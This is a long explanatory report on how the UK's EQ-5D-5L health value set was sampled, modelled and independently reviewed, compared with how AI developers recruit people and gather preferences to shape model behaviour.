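The survey's designers chose six of the 86 states by hand: the worst state (55555) and the five states with a single slight problem. They chose the other 80 by simulation. They set amounts by which each problem lowers a state's value and used them to generate artificial answers from 1,000 respondents. Then they drew 80 states at random and checked how well the answers to those states recovered the amounts. After 10,000 draws, they kept the set that did best while covering the levels evenly. They divided the 80 states into ten blocks of eight, each with a mix of mild and severe states, and added 55555 and one of the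 five mildest states to every block. Each respondent values one block.

The designers set the number of people per block using a pilot with 121 answers per state. The pilot's standard error, which measures how far a sample's average is likely to be from the population's, was about 0.01 for mild states and 0.056 for severe ones. The designers judged that 100 answers per state would be precise enough, so the ten blocks needed 1,000 people in total.

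If a severe state's value is estimated only from its own 100 answers, that spread leaves a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. In the earlier example, a smaller difference, the 0.085 between the time trade-off and the standard gamble, could change a funding decision. The model narrows the margin because it estimates only twenty amounts from around 10,000 answers.

Independent reviewers of the English study criticised its sample of about 1,000 because it had no formal justification or analysis of sampling error and was small compared with other health and social surveys. The lack of a formal justification is partly defensible, because a valuation study does not test a hypothesis and so cannot use the usual clinical trial calculation of the sample needed to detect an effect. But researchers could still decide how precise a value needs to be for the decisions that depend on it, and calculate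 the sample size from that. The UK team did not do this either. It raised the sample to 1,200 and acknowledged that it had based the figure on experience in 27 countries, not on a formal calculation.

Data from an Indian study, which had valued far more states than usual, showed that adding states improved a model's predictions while adding answers per state did not. So the UK team assigned the extra 200 people to two new blocks containing 16 new states, bringing the total to 102 states. With twelve blocks, about 100 people valued each typical state, while all 1,200 valued 55555.

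Developers who collect feedback on AI answers also have to choose between more annotators per comparison and more comparisons. They can't rely on the Indian result to decide, because it holds for a model with a small set of parameters that every new health state helps to estimate, and AI prompts have no such set. The result also concerns the accuracy of an average, whereas a developer who wants to know how much people disagree about one answer needs many people to judge it.

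### From 102 states to 3,125 values

The additive formula fills in the states that nobody valued. With amounts invented for illustration, suppose the model subtracts 0.05 for slight trouble walking, 0.09 for moderate pain and 0.07 for slight anxiety. State 21132 then has the value

1 − (0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.07) = 0.79

whether or not any respondent has seen it.

The real set gives 55555 a value of −0.567, so the five largest amounts add up to 1.567. Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, in *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, scored all 3,125 states with it and found a mean of 0.322. In a purely additive set, these two numbers also fix the average of the three states in between where every dimension is at the same level. Each level of a dimension occurs in a fifth of all states, so the mean of the whole set equals the mean of 11111, 22222, 33333, 44444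 and 55555. The middle three must then average

(5 × 0.322 − 1 + 0.567) / 3 = 0.39

If every step down in health lowered the value by the same amount, the values would average 0.22. So the early steps away from full health, taken together, lower the value less than the later ones.

The formula assumes that severe pain lowers a state's value by the same amount whether or not the person is also depressed. Critics of the English study objected to this. A model with a separate adjustment for every pair of problems would need 160 more amounts (ten pairs of dimensions, with sixteen combinations of levels in each), and 102 states are too few to estimate them. Rowen and colleagues replied that they knew of no evidence that such adjustments were needed. They planned to test one simpler adjustment, for having severe or extreme problems on more than one dimension, and to keep it only if it was statistically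 significant, stable and sensible, and improved the model.

#### The floor at −1

The composite task's floor of −1 biases the averages for severe states upward. Suppose five people's true values for a state are −0.2, −0.5, −0.8, −1.3 and −1.7. Their average is −0.9, but the interview records the last two as −1, so the recorded average is −0.7.

Statisticians call such answers censored, and the Tobit model is a standard way to handle them. It assumes that true values spread around their average in a bell curve. It treats an answer above the floor as exact and an answer at −1 as "−1 or lower". The model then finds the amounts that make the recorded answers most likely. For severe states, its estimate is lower than the plain average of the answers. The size of the difference depends on the assumed bell curve, because the survey recorded no values below −1.

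#### Ten answers from each person

The 12,000 or so answers came from only 1,200 people. Someone who is reluctant to give up any life will tend to value all ten of their states highly, so their answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The random effects version of the Tobit model adds a personal term:

true value = 1 − (sum of the amounts for the state) + (this person's general tendency) + (random variation)

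The personal term averages zero across people and does not appear in the final value set. Its main purpose is to keep the model from overstating the precision of the data.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* acknowledges that no single model handled every feature of the data. The usual random effects Tobit model assumes the same random variation for every state, but people disagree much more about severe states than about mild ones. In EuroQol's pilot, the standard errors differed by a factor of more than five. The heteroscedastic Tobit model lets the variation grow with severity, but in its usual form it does not include the personal term. The choice of model can affect the values as well as their precision, because the assumed variation determines how far below −1 the model places the hidden answers.

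#### Choosing the model

The team listed four candidate models and ranked its criteria for choosing between them. The first criterion was whether the amounts were in logical order, so that worse problems never raised a value. The second was how many of the steps between levels were statistically significant. The third was two standard measures of fit that penalise needless complexity, and the last was the average size of the prediction errors. If the criteria disagreed, the team would follow the higher-ranked one. If two neighbouring levels came out in the wrong order, the team would merge them by giving both the same amount.

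Fixing the order of the criteria beforehand stopped the researchers from trying several models and then finding reasons to choose the one whose values they liked. The order is debatable, since prediction error came last even though the model's main purpose is to predict values for states that nobody had valued. Logical order came first partly because a health service could hardly defend a table that gives a worse health state a higher value.

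The chosen set meets that first test. Mumford and colleagues checked all 12,500 ways a state can worsen by one level on one dimension, and none raised the value. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula is additive and the 12,500 changes involve only twenty distinct steps. But NICE's interim method, which converted EQ-5D-5L answers to values on the older scale, failed the test in 1,425 cases.

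### The new values beside the old ones

The worst state has almost the same value in the old and new sets, but *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) shows that the values in between are quite different.

| | EQ-5D-3L set | New EQ-5D-5L set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Worst state | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average of all states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
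| Median of all states | 0.109 | 0.336 |

These averages count every possible state once, however rare it is, so they describe the tables and not the health of the population.

Much of the difference comes from a term in the old model that subtracts 0.269, on top of the separate amounts, from any state with an extreme problem on any dimension. Biz and colleagues count 211 such states out of 243, so the term lowers the old average by about 0.23, more than the whole gap between the two averages. A model without the term would probably have offset part of this by subtracting larger amounts for extreme problems. Still, the comparison shows how much the form of a model can affect a value set, and that a rise in the average need not mean the public now minds ill health less.

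The relative weight of the dimensions changed too. Anxiety/depression and usual activities count for more than in the 3L set. OHE adds that mobility and self-care count for less, and that pain/discomfort still counts for the most. OHE warns that the questionnaire and the interview method changed at the same time, so comparing the two sets cannot show whether the differences come from a change in British attitudes, particularly to mental health, or from the change in measurement.

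### How other countries did it

EuroQol's protocol sets the questions and the health states but gives no rules for recruiting people, choosing a model or picking the final value set. Rowen, Mukuria and McDool (2022), in *A systematic review of the methodologies and modelling approaches used to generate...*, compared 29 studies that produced 27 national value sets and found that researchers made these decisions in many different ways.

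Sample size was the most uniform feature of the studies, ranging from 805 in Uruguay to 1,451 in Portugal, except in Sweden, where nearly 26,000 people valued their own current health in a postal survey. Almost all the studies tried to match the population on age and sex. Fifteen also matched on region, ten on education, five on socioeconomic group, four on urban or rural residence, three on ethnicity and two on religion. Only five reported formally testing whether the sample matched the population.

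Studies differed more in which answers they threw out. All of them removed data from interviewers who failed EuroQol's checks, where those checks applied, and many went further:

| What the researchers removed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Values that respondents said they would reconsider | 11 |
| Respondents whose values tended to rise as states got worse | 8 |
| Respondents who gave every state the same value | 7 |
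| Respondents who valued 55555 at least as highly as the mildest state | 4 |
| Respondents who gave every state the same value, unless that value was 1 | 2 |
| Nothing further | 4 |

The third and fifth rows differ only in how they treat people who refuse to give up any time. The third row excludes them, along with people who had not engaged with the task. The fifth keeps them, because a person might really be unwilling to trade life for health.

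For the final set, ten countries used time trade-off answers alone and seventeen combined them with discrete choices. Most, like the UK, estimated twenty amounts. China and Malaysia used a model with only eight numbers. Five are the amounts for the worst level of each dimension, and three are fractions, shared by all dimensions, that give the levels in between. If moderate problems have the fraction 0.3, moderate pain takes away 30% of what extreme pain does, and moderate anxiety 30% of what extreme anxiety does. This model needs less data, but it assumes that the steps between levels have the same relative size on every dimension.

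Reasons for choosing the final model also varied. Most researchers cited fit, logical order, statistical significance or simplicity. Five studies reported no assessment of how well their models performed. No study reported involving patients, the public or the agencies that would use the values in the choice of model, though the review notes that some may have done so without reporting it. Rowen and colleagues ask whether researchers' own recommendation is enough for a table that governs public spending. Two of the three reviewers later led the UK study, whose plan gave the steering group and members of the public a chance to comment before the team chose a value set.

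### What a representative sample secures

NICE requires a value set to be based on the preferences of a representative sample of the UK population. In the UK study, this meant that the sample roughly matched the population by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic group and nation. The survey's purpose is to get the right average value for each health state, and matching the population on these characteristics achieves that only if, within each group, the people who took part value health in much the same way as those who did not.

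Suppose that 20% of a population would never give up any life for better health, and so value every state at 1, while everyone else gives a certain state 0.4 on average. The population's average is 0.52. Now suppose that the people who refuse to trade are less than half as likely to volunteer as everyone else, and so make up only 10% of the sample. The sample's average is 0.46, even if it matches the census on every quota. If the analysts then remove everyone who gave all states the same value, the average falls to 0.40. Low turnout and a plausible rule about data quality have together removed a minority view, and a table of the sample's age and sex would not reveal the loss.

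The traits that affect such answers may not be the ones in the census. Two countries in the review set quotas for religion, and researchers in Poland included religiosity in their model. Having people to live for may also matter, since a parent of small children may be less willing to give up years of life. *Time trade-off with someone to live for* examines this with 542 Norwegian interviews. The researchers recruited partly through day-care centres and primary schools, because parents of young children are hard to reach, and they recruited extra people from ethnic minorities and poorer groups.

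People also drop out during the interview. In the UK study, interviewers stopped if a respondent became distressed or could not manage the task, and the analysts excluded those interviews. This is humane and probably unavoidable, but it removes people whose experience of poor health or anxiety may be most relevant. *Completing the time trade-off with respondents who are older, in poorer health* describes how everyone in the Norwegian study filled in a questionnaire about their health and background, including those who did not finish the trade-off tasks, which let the researchers compare the people who finished with those who gave up.

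A developer who balances a pool of annotators by age, sex and country, and then drops the ones who seem careless, runs the same risk. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed some of the majority verdicts. The developer can check for part of this problem by comparing the pool's make-up and average ratings before and after the removals, but this cannot account for people who never signed up.

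## Surveys and public consultations used to shape AI models

Health economists match their samples to the census before the first interview, whereas AI developers have mostly left recruitment to contractors and published little about the labellers. One of the better documented cases is HH, the set of choices between AI answers that Anthropic published in 2022 with its work on "helpful and harmless" assistants. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that 115 people made its 169,352 choices, all in English. The average labeller made nearly 1,500 choices and has about ten times the weight in HH that one of the 1,200 respondents has in the UK value set.

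Each HH prompt went to a single labeller, and the published data do not show who made which choice, so they can't be used to work out how often two labellers would have disagreed. In the UK study, about 100 people valued each typical state. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe missing information about labellers as a common gap in such datasets. They add that labellers often work to a developer's narrow definition of a good answer, and that developers rarely document how they arrived at it. The details developers report tend to be brief. For the raters in one Anthropic experiment, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the country (the US), the contractor (Surge AI) and the minimum pay ($15.50 an hour). This lack of detail is consistent with the standard training method, which, as Halpern and colleagues note,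 treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise.

Since 2023, researchers have chosen participants more deliberately in four projects: those by Huang et al., Kirk et al., Zhang et al., and OpenAI (*Collective alignment*, 2025).

| Project | Who took part | How the researchers chose them | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | 1,002 US adults | Matched to the population on age, gender, income and region | Voted on principles for an AI system and proposed new ones |
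| PRISM (University of Oxford and others, 2023) | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | English speakers on the online platform Prolific; census-matched samples in the UK and US | Talked to AI models and rated their answers |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | A spread of ages, education and AI use; everyone had to read English | Ranked four answers to each prompt and explained why |
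| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Hired through a labelling platform; a subset of 2,215 balances age, gender and ethnicity | Picked the best of four answers, mostly not in English |

### Voting on principles

Anthropic's project builds on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The model first learns to revise its own answers to fit these principles. An AI system then picks the answer from each pair that better fits a principle, a job human labellers would otherwise do. Whoever writes the list therefore has much of the influence that labellers have in ordinary training.

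Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write principles for an AI model's behaviour. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements, and had to vote on at least 30 before they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything.

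The survey company could not balance the sample on race, and Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot. They thought this exclusion would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and some of them will have encountered these systems since.

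To combine the votes, Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement then received a score, called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Multiplying the groups' support rates penalises a statement that one group dislikes. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 95% of A and 70% of B support has nearly 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74, so it ranks higher. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly meets this objection, but only for minorities large and distinct enough for the software to sort into their own group.

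The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest-scoring statement they included scored 0.723, which means about 85% support in each of the two groups if both agreed equally. If the software had found three groups, the same score would have required about 90% in each. Health economists make similar choices when they pick a statistical model, and the UK team fixed its criteria in advance. Huang and colleagues published their data and code and listed where they had to use their own judgement.

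The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The models scored almost the same on language and mathematics tests (72.3% and 72.4% on one, 85.6% and 85.2% on the other), and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test. The models' harm ratings differed by 22 points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues read this as slightly favouring the standard model, but their table labels the score "harmfulness", which would mean the difference favours the model with the public constitution.

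The model with the public's principles nonetheless gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's own request for impartiality, because the model declined more often to give political opinions. Surveying a population's rules for an AI system is evidently different from surveying its opinions, and a developer has to choose which to collect.

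### Choosing between answers

Participants mostly agreed about principles. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. Participants may agree much less about actual answers, because almost everyone can support "be unbiased" while disagreeing about which answer is biased.

PRISM measured preferences in conditions closer to actual use. Each participant had about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Before the conversations, participants had rated how much various qualities mattered to them. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100 with little variation between people, while the importance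 of a model sharing their values averaged 54 and varied widely. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring a particular answer.

No model was the first choice of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model came first 45% of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random, well above the 25% expected by chance.

People can also choose only from what they are offered. The designers of a EuroQol survey select health states to cover both mild and severe ones, but the answers in a preference dataset usually come from language models and may resemble one another. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. For each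 prompt, they chose among four answers, of which two reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The values came from the World Values Survey, which contrasts traditional outlooks with secular ones, and an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression.

People's choices spread across the whole range in every country. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular, self-expressive side, in a region that covered only 41% of people's positions. The main analysis left out every case where someone preferred the Llama answer, so the 41% figure may make people look further from the models than they are. In a second measurement without this problem, only 15% of sets of four answers drawn from a model in the usual way contained any answer that leaned traditional.

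To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then used PRISM's prompts to train models to favour each set of values in turn. Training barely worked with the ordinary answers, even when they came from 21 different models, but with the diverse answers the trained model beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge with the same preferences throughout labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answer options but does not measure how well people liked the results. Even a perfectly representative sample of people would have taught the model very little by choosing among four nearly identical answers.

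Community Alignment uses these more varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that is not visible in HH. Labellers earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

### Who decides what changes

PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets, so their effect depends on who trains on them. OpenAI ran its survey for a more direct purpose, to find disagreements with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

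Participants ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on one model's reading of a document that OpenAI calls underspecified, and because no single ranking can match all participants when they disagree with each other.

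OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the wording that raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people valued answers that recognized indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, whereas respondents in the UK health survey could withdraw answers they reconsidered.

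OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists customised political content and erotica among the ideas OpenAI rejected as too risky. The company's reasoning has some merit, since participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time and had little reason to think about mass political manipulation. NICE's committees also consider factors that the public survey leaves out. But the value set is separate from those factors, so a critic can see what the public preferred before anyone adjusted it. OpenAI published its participants' responses, which allows some of the same checking, but it weighed them against other considerations inside the company.

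OpenAI had consulted the public before. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a two-week exercise in June 2023 in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked and proposed priorities for making AI safe. OpenAI promised to consider the results and respond, though not to follow them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions further pilots with about 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment. None of these exercises gave the public a binding vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that efforts to democratise alignment do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted. This slightly understates the effect of the 2025 survey, which led to changes in the Model Spec, although OpenAI chose which changes to make.

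A more recent proposal would give the public a continuing role. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, set out a procedure for nationally funded models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose changes to a model's constitution, and a deliberative body would review them at regular intervals. Each provision would carry one of three labels:

- settled, if deliberation produced agreement;
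- contested, if a disagreement about values persists and follows social groups, in which case the minority's wording stays in the document beside the main text;
- underdetermined, if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example where countries' laws conflict.

Anthropic's procedure dropped a statement that divided the two groups, and a value set hides such differences by averaging them. The Danish scheme would keep both positions on record, so anyone could check whether the same group kept losing. It leaves the people who train and deploy a model to decide how the model should behave under a contested provision.

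Beltoft and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated citizens. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned members held 75% of the seats in the deliberative body. A body strong enough to block half the population's proposals could also block proposals it merely dislikes, so how its members get their seats matters a lot.

### Does a different sample produce a different model?

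Careful sampling matters if different groups of people would choose different models, and PRISM offers an indirect test of whether they do. Kirk and colleagues used its data to simulate small panels choosing one existing model for everybody. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the US data, all-male panels chose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by mixed panels. All-white panels of 100 did at least as well as representative panels on the population's average rating but left non-white people worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

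In the most direct test, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different people's ratings (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each rated five AI answers on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did.

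The researchers trained each of seven open models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. They also varied how they collected and combined the ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results. The differences below are averages over the seven models, and 0.05 corresponds to about 5 percentage points.

| What differed in training | Quality scored | Difference |
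|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point instead of two-point ratings | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

The sample changes the model by a modest but statistically reliable amount. For toxicity, keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as changing the sex of the raters. Part of this difference could come from having more data, since keeping every rating leaves about three times as much as one verdict per answer. But averaging the ratings also gives one verdict per answer, and it reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping them all (0.229 against 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote). An average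 retains some information about how strongly people felt, which a vote discards. Training only on answers where all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so that model had very little data to learn from.

Ali and colleagues describe the models trained on liberal, white and female ratings as improved. The experiment can't show that they improved, because GPT-4o-mini judged the models, and its standards for emotional awareness may resemble one group's. Its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standards may also resemble one group's. The differences do show that the models learned something specific to each group. The differences were also limited to the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

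Within each group, people still disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers also dispute how much demographic traits explain. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which adding one trait at a time, such as age or gender, did not improve predictions of toxicity labels. Using the same data, the paper finds that combinations of traits contribute substantially. If combinations matter, separate quotas for each trait may miss some of the variation they are meant to capture.

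### Language models in place of respondents

Interviews are slow and expensive, so some researchers have proposed asking a language model to answer as a given person would. They call the results silicon samples. Evidence on how well this works comes from several kinds of survey.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, is the closest of these to health valuation. They used real answers from people with a history of cancer to create 50 synthetic patients, each with 48 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 53% with five choices to learn from and 64% with ten, and Cheng and colleagues report that it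 levelled off after that. Such a method could shorten a long interview, but it would save little time in the UK value set study, where each respondent values only ten states.

A simple linear formula may predict people's preferences better than a language model. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), researchers asked people a series of questions about heart transplantation and fitted a linear formula to each person's answers, much like the sum of amounts behind a value set. They then asked ten more questions. Among people who had explained their answers in writing, the formula predicted 82.3% of the new answers correctly. The best language model set-up predicted 79.2%, although the models could read the explanations and some also received the formula.

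Wang (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, reports that the best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, predicted household energy choices with 77% average accuracy. Accuracy improved when the prompt drew on a conventional statistical analysis of choices, which again requires human data. All these models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may predict better. Accuracy is also limited because people do not always repeat their own answers.

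Accuracy on individual answers is the wrong measure for a population scale. Suppose 70% of people prefer treatment A. A language model that predicts A for everybody is right 70% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 was, but its simulated population is unanimous. The Bradley–Terry formula would give A a lead of about 0.85 on the real answers and an infinite lead on the simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models' own answers vary far less than people's preferences, so this is a realistic worry, although a model instructed to play many different people should vary more than one answering for itself.

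Several studies find that models' errors are larger for some groups than for others, which makes the errors less likely to cancel in an average. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), on public opinion in Singapore, cites earlier work in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' judgements of online content with those of human annotators. In most of its tests, the models' judgements were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa.

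Describing the person in more detail does not reliably improve a model's agreement with human annotators. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding attributes to the prompt can lower it. Agreement was already weak with no attributes, between 0.10 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An analyst who builds a silicon sample must choose the model, the wording of the prompt and the description of each simulated person. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that the results depend on such choices. Analysts need answers from real people to find out which choices work, but they have the fewest for the groups that are hardest to recruit, which are also the groups they are most tempted to simulate.

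## Independent review of a value set and the decision to adopt it

Analysts' choices were also central to the dispute over England's first value set for the EQ-5D-5L. A team led by the Office of Health Economics (OHE) based the value set on 996 interviews, released it in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2018. In 2017 the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review. UK government practice requires such checks on models that drive policy, and the value set could have affected hundreds of decisions over decades.

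A research unit run by the universities of Sheffield and York reviewed the value set, using the raw answers and 82 files of statistical code that the English team supplied. In *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020) reported serious problems with both the data and the model.

### Problems in the answers

The reviewers counted an answer as inconsistent if a respondent gave a clearly worse state, such as 22111, a value equal to or higher than that of a better state, such as 21111. In the sample used to produce the value set, 47% of respondents valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, compared with 24% in the older EQ-5D-3L study.

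The reviewers also listed ten warning signs of poor answers. The share of respondents who showed at least one depended on which signs they included:

| Warning signs included | Original sample | After the English team's exclusions | People whose answers the team left unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for every state; fewer than five different values; some state valued below 55555; or a mild state valued no higher than 55555 | 52% | 48% | 44% |
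| All of these, plus answers only in whole years, or repeated answers at exactly "as bad as dead" with none lower | 71% | 68% | 61% |
| All of these, plus inconsistency on more than a fifth of states | 77% | 75% | 67% |
| All of these, plus any inconsistency at all | 94% | 93% | 91% |

The English team excluded 88 people and overrode or specially treated at least one answer from each of another 308, but these steps removed few of the warning signs.

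Fifty-four percent of respondents said it was hard to decide how many years to give up, but they showed fewer warning signs than those who found it easy. The reviewers suggest that people who took the task seriously struggled with it, while people who rushed could truthfully report no difficulty. If so, self-reported difficulty is a poor reason to discard a respondent's answers, and perhaps an annotator's too.

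### Problems in the model

The English team used a hybrid model of TTO answers and discrete choices. It assumed three groups of people who agreed on how bad problems were relative to one another, but differed in how heavily they weighed ill health overall:

value of a state in group g = 1 − (scale for group g) × (sum of the amounts for the state)

Without a further restriction, this model has no unique solution. An amount of 0.2 with a scale of 1 gives the same value as an amount of 0.4 with a scale of 0.5, so no set of answers could show which is right. Statisticians call such a model unidentified and usually fix one of the scales. The English team instead assumed, before looking at the data, that one group's scale was very close to 1. The reviewers argued that such a strong assumption does not solve the problem.

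The team estimated the model by simulation, which produces a long chain of possible values for each number in the model. Once the chain converges, or settles into a stable pattern, its average is a usable estimate. The team discarded the first 2,000 steps and used the next 5,000. The reviewers found that the chain had not converged, and it still did not converge when they fixed one scale and ran 60,000 steps.

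### The English team's reply

Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, answered the review point by point. They were most convincing about which answers count as bad. Someone who values 44444 at −1 cannot value 55555 any lower, because the task stops at −1, yet the reviewers counted that tie as an inconsistency. Someone who cares most about length of life might value 55555 at 0.8, which leaves only five possible answers from 0.8 upwards for all the other states. Rounding to whole years does not bias an average unless people tend to round in the same direction.

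The team counted everyone interviewed in each study and found that 56.7% of respondents to the new survey had at least one inconsistency, compared with 75.2% in the 3L study. This does not refute the reviewers' comparison. The 3L respondents had more chances to be inconsistent because they valued twelve states instead of ten, and having at least one inconsistency is not the same as being inconsistent on a fifth of the states.

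Van Hout and colleagues also argued that the errors largely cancelled out, because the gaps between people's answers and the model's predictions were spread almost evenly around zero, even for inconsistent answers. But a model fitted to a set of answers will lie near the middle of them even if they are all biased in the same direction. If an interviewer never explains that a state can be worse than dead, that interviewer's respondents will value severe states too highly, which will raise the model's values for those states.

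The team replied that the model's lack of a unique solution matters little, because different combinations of scales and amounts lead to the same predictions. They had also fitted simpler models by other methods and obtained similar values. They acknowledged that parts of the chain jumped between positive and negative numbers, because they had written each amount as a square to keep it from going negative. The jumps are harmless in themselves, since 0.3 and −0.3 both square to 0.09. The reviewers had also found that the numbers linking the TTO answers to the discrete choices did not settle, but the team denied this.

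### Is an answer of 1 a limit or a hidden value?

Statisticians treat an answer at the floor of −1 as censored because the respondent's true value may be lower. The English team also treated answers of 1, the top of the scale, as censored. The reviewers objected that the true value cannot be higher than 1. An answer of 1 means that the respondent would give up no time to be rid of a problem, and a state with problems cannot be worth more than full health.

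Suppose that each person's answer comes from an underlying score, and that the scores follow a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s. The survey records any score above 1 as 1. The same curve fits the answers best whichever side is right, but the two sides calculate the state's value from it differently. If scores above 1 are real but hidden, the average value is simply m. If 1 is a true limit, the average is

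m × Φ(a) − s × φ(a) + (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (1 − m) / s

Here Φ(a) is the share of the curve below the ceiling of 1, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. The last term counts everyone at the ceiling as 1. The result is always lower than m because the formula moves the part of the curve above 1 down to 1.

If m is 0.95 and s is 0.2, then a is 0.25, about 60% of the curve lies below the limit, and the average is 0.893. These numbers are invented, but they closely match the real ones for state 11211 (slight problems with usual activities), which had a published value of 0.950 and an average answer of 0.893. Across the five mildest states, the published values were 0.05 to 0.08 above the average answers.

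This is enough to change a funding decision. If a treatment costs £2,000 a year and cures people in state 11211, the published value gives a gain of 0.05 QALYs a year and an ICER of £40,000. The average answer gives a gain of 0.107 QALYs a year and an ICER of about £18,700. NICE's threshold range lies between these two ICERs.

Van Hout and colleagues deny ever thinking that values above 1 were possible. They argue that a person whose true value is 0.98 can mistakenly answer 0.8 but not 1.16, so mistakes lower the average for mild states, and that censoring corrects for this. Their predictions are close to the median answer, which was 0.95 for all five states.

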